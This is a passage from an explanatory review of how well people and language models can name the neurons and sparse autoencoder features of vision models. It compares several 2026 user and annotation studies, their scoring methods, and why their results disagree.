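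Labelling separate ranges of activation can help when a unit responds more strongly to one concept than to another. Linear Explanations found this pattern in the neuron that responds strongly to snow and less strongly to dogs. Its label could be "snow at high activations, dogs at moderate ones". But O'Mahony and colleagues cite a neuron that responds equally strongly to cat paws and parts of cars, and no division into ranges would separate those. Each range also needs its own label and boundary, which makes the method more likely to fit noise.

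*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* provides some indirect evidence on ranges. It matches SAE features to concepts that people have marked in images, using either the strength of each activation or only whether the feature is active. On everyday scenes, matching by strength worked about as well as matching by whether the feature is active when the SAE was small or medium-sized, but on birds it did hardly better than chance. The features matched by strength also responded less reliably when a concept was added to or removed from an image. Strength seems to add little for SAE features, though the result may not hold for ordinary neurons, which are more often polysemantic.

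### Splitting the layer into SAE features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can separate the concepts before labelling starts. If the separation works, the dog faces and the cupcakes activate different features, and each feature needs only a short label.

The total length of the description still grows, because there are many more features than neurons. Chiaburu and colleagues trained SAEs with 12,288 features on activations with only 384 or 768 dimensions. A single concept can also be split between features. "Striped belly", for example, may need one feature for stripes and another for bellies.

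The features also vary from one SAE to the next. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) trained a second SAE for each of six vision models, changing only the random starting point. They found a similar direction in the second SAE for 84% of the first SAE's features in DINOv2 but only 50% in CLIP, so half the labels for CLIP's features would describe something the second SAE doesn't contain.

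Larger SAEs also make chance matches more likely. In the concept-annotation study, even an untrained SAE matched the human concepts better as it grew from 128 to 4,096 features, because there were more features to choose from. The researchers therefore subtract the untrained SAE's score from the trained one's.

### How many units can people name?

The most often quoted figure comes from FALCON, the method that deletes words shared with contrasting images. Kalibhat and colleagues report that roughly 20% of features met their criterion, and Bouanani and colleagues later cited this figure as evidence that many neurons can't be described concisely. But the criterion only counts the images that activate a feature very strongly, without testing whether they have anything in common. Kalibhat and colleagues say that a feature that meets it may still not be explainable. One feature they show responds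 to both mushrooms and water towers. A feature could also fail the criterion and still have an obvious theme, so 20% isn't an estimate of how many features people can name.

Kalibhat and colleagues found that pairs of features were often easier to name than single features, because the images that strongly activate both features have more in common. But a layer of 2,048 features has about 2.1 million pairs, and a name for what two features share doesn't describe what else each one responds to.

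Three studies from 2026 measured SAE features more directly.

**Naming and pointing.** Colin and colleagues compared DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP with two vision transformers trained on labelled images. They chose 559 images of different kinds of object and took the three SAE features that mattered most for classifying each one, which gave 545 to 1,305 different features per model. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image that activates it, the nine images that activate it most, and heatmaps. They then either clicked where the feature would be active in a new image or described the feature in their own words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

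The score for a click depends on *p*, the share of the image with a lower heatmap value than the clicked point. If *m* is the same share for the heatmap's average value, a click above the average scores

0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m)

For example, if m is 0.6 and p is 0.9, the score is 0.875. A click at the average value scores 0.5, which counts as chance, and the best possible click scores 1. The table shows each model's median for the first three measures, with clicks as percentages, and its average confidence:

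| Measure | Supervised, small | Supervised, base | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Description matches top images | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Descriptions match each other | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

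The scores in the second row come from a CLIP model. Chance is 0.19, and the highest scores are about 0.35. People evidently learned something about the features of every model. They did best with the supervised models, whose features tend to be active in small, well-defined regions. The choice of features may also have helped those models, since a network trained on ImageNet's classes probably has features that correspond to those classes.

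These figures don't measure the share of features that people could name. The test of the descriptions was also mild, because the comparison used only top images. Colin and colleagues say they couldn't test free-form descriptions directly against the models. Generating images from the descriptions would have been a partial test.

**Matching human annotations.** The concept-annotation study starts from the concepts instead of the features. The concepts are 312 bird attributes in CUB and 80 kinds of object in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. For each concept, the method finds the feature whose active images best match the images annotated with that concept. It then adds features that cover annotated images not yet covered, and stops when the F1 score no longer improves.

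Groups of up to three features matched concepts better than single features. When groups could have up to 20 features, half of the bird attributes needed five or fewer, and very few needed more than ten. For one type of SAE on COCO, groups scored 0.34 with 256 features and 0.40 with 2,048, after subtracting the untrained SAE's score. All the SAEs did clearly worse than classifiers trained directly on the vision model's activations, so the matched features miss some of the information about the concepts that the activations contain.

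To test whether the features respond to the concepts themselves, the researchers made 2,933 pairs of bird images that differ in one attribute, and 2,534 pairs of scenes with and without one kind of object. Features from untrained SAEs showed almost no consistent response to the edits. Among trained SAEs, medium-sized ones generally worked best, because some larger ones matched more annotations but responded less reliably to the edits.

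A feature that matches the annotations poorly may still have a name. The features matched to "orange upperparts" responded to orange birds in general, including birds that were orange underneath. "Orange" would be a good label for them, but the match counts as a partial failure because the annotations specify a body part. We also can't tell from the study how many of the unmatched features have names that aren't on its lists.

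**Predicting activations from a label.** Chiaburu and colleagues used their patch-level score, which relies on patch captions, to test three types of SAE on three vision models and three datasets. In each of the 27 set-ups, they scored the 200 features with the highest average activation. The average correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. When they shuffled the captions in one set-up, the average correlation fell to −0.01, so the captions do carry information.

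They also report that between 36% and 81% of features had a statistically significant correlation. Not all of these features can be assumed to have a nameable concept, because negative correlations count too, and with 160 patches per test, a correlation of about 0.16 is enough for significance. In one set-up, 57% of features had a significant correlation although the median correlation was 0.05, so some labels must have predicted the opposite of what the feature did.

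In a small user study, 16 people labelled two features, which Chiaburu and colleagues call "branches" and "water", and predicted their activations. The average correlations between predicted and actual activations were 0.51 and 0.63, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. Both features are easy to name, and the researchers excluded people whose descriptions of both were missing or very vague. The study therefore provides little evidence about features that are hard to name.

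### Why the studies disagree

Colin and colleagues found that the features of supervised transformers were easier to interpret than those of DINOv2 and SigLIP. Chiaburu and colleagues' results point the other way. Their figures here are averages over the nine set-ups for each vision model:

| | Vision transformer | DINOv2 | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks (Colin and colleagues, supervised base model) | 86.0 | 71.0 | 71.4 |
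| Predicted activations (Chiaburu and colleagues) | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

The most likely explanation is that the studies measured different abilities on different features. Colin and colleagues' participants saw the images, while the language model read only captions, which lose visual detail. Colin and colleagues chose features that mattered for classification and excluded any that were active on more than 10% of patches. Chiaburu and colleagues chose features with high average activations, which favours widely active ones. Their test suits a feature for "sky" or "feathers" but not one for a small part of an object. The model sizes and SAEs also differed, so the difference in measures may not explain the whole reversal.

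The SAE settings probably explain much of the range in Chiaburu and colleagues' scores. Their lowest scores, between 0.02 and 0.16, came from SAEs with 20% of their features, or about 2,460, active at once. The SAEs with only 100 active features scored between 0.28 and 0.43. Colin and colleagues allowed 38 active features, and in the concept-annotation study, matches deteriorated with many more than 32. The low scores are therefore stronger evidence against SAEs that are hardly sparse than against SAEs in general.

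Chiaburu and colleagues also report extremely low MonoSemanticity scores, from 0.0004 to 0.106, but these don't necessarily mean that almost every feature is a mixture. The formula in their paper multiplies the similarity of two images by the feature's activation on each, then averages over all pairs of images in the dataset. A pair counts as zero if the feature is inactive on either image, as a sparse feature is for most pairs. A feature that was fully active on 100 identical images out of 10,000 and inactive on the rest would score only about 0.0001. This helps explain why the set-up with the best predictions (0.43) had a MonoSemanticity score of just 0.001. In the concept-annotation study, the measure also barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

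### Patterns that are consistent but hard to name

Some units respond to one thing that has no convenient name. O'Mahony and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to elliptical shapes in many kinds of object. Listing the objects would make the neuron look polysemantic, even though the images obviously share a shape. When they suggested the label "curvy" for another set of images, one expert preferred "sinusoidal". Both words describe the same pattern, but someone reading them would expect different images.

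A longer description can help. MILAN labelled one neuron "the top boundaries of horizontal objects", which is clumsy but informative. Words are less suited to describing exact sizes and angles, as the study of macaque neurons also found. A label such as "fine diagonal texture" leaves out how fine the texture is and which way it runs, but a few example images show both.

Colin and colleagues' two tasks could help find such units. If people can reliably click where a feature will be active but describe it in different ways, the feature probably has a consistent meaning that is hard to put into words. If they can neither locate it nor agree on a description, it may be a mixture of concepts, or just too subtle for them. Their confidence is a poor guide, since it was highest for DINOv2, whose features they located least accurately.

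Keeping the images beside the label is therefore useful even when the label is good. The images should include some that activate the unit only moderately, because the top few may all show only one of the things the unit responds to. For units whose labels fail on new images, it seems better to show the images without a label than to add a phrase like "similar color patterns", which looks like an explanation but barely helps anyone predict what activates the unit. But nobody can find an unlabelled unit by searching for a word, so in an audit like the MILAN team's search for face units, someone would have to look through the unlabelled units by eye.
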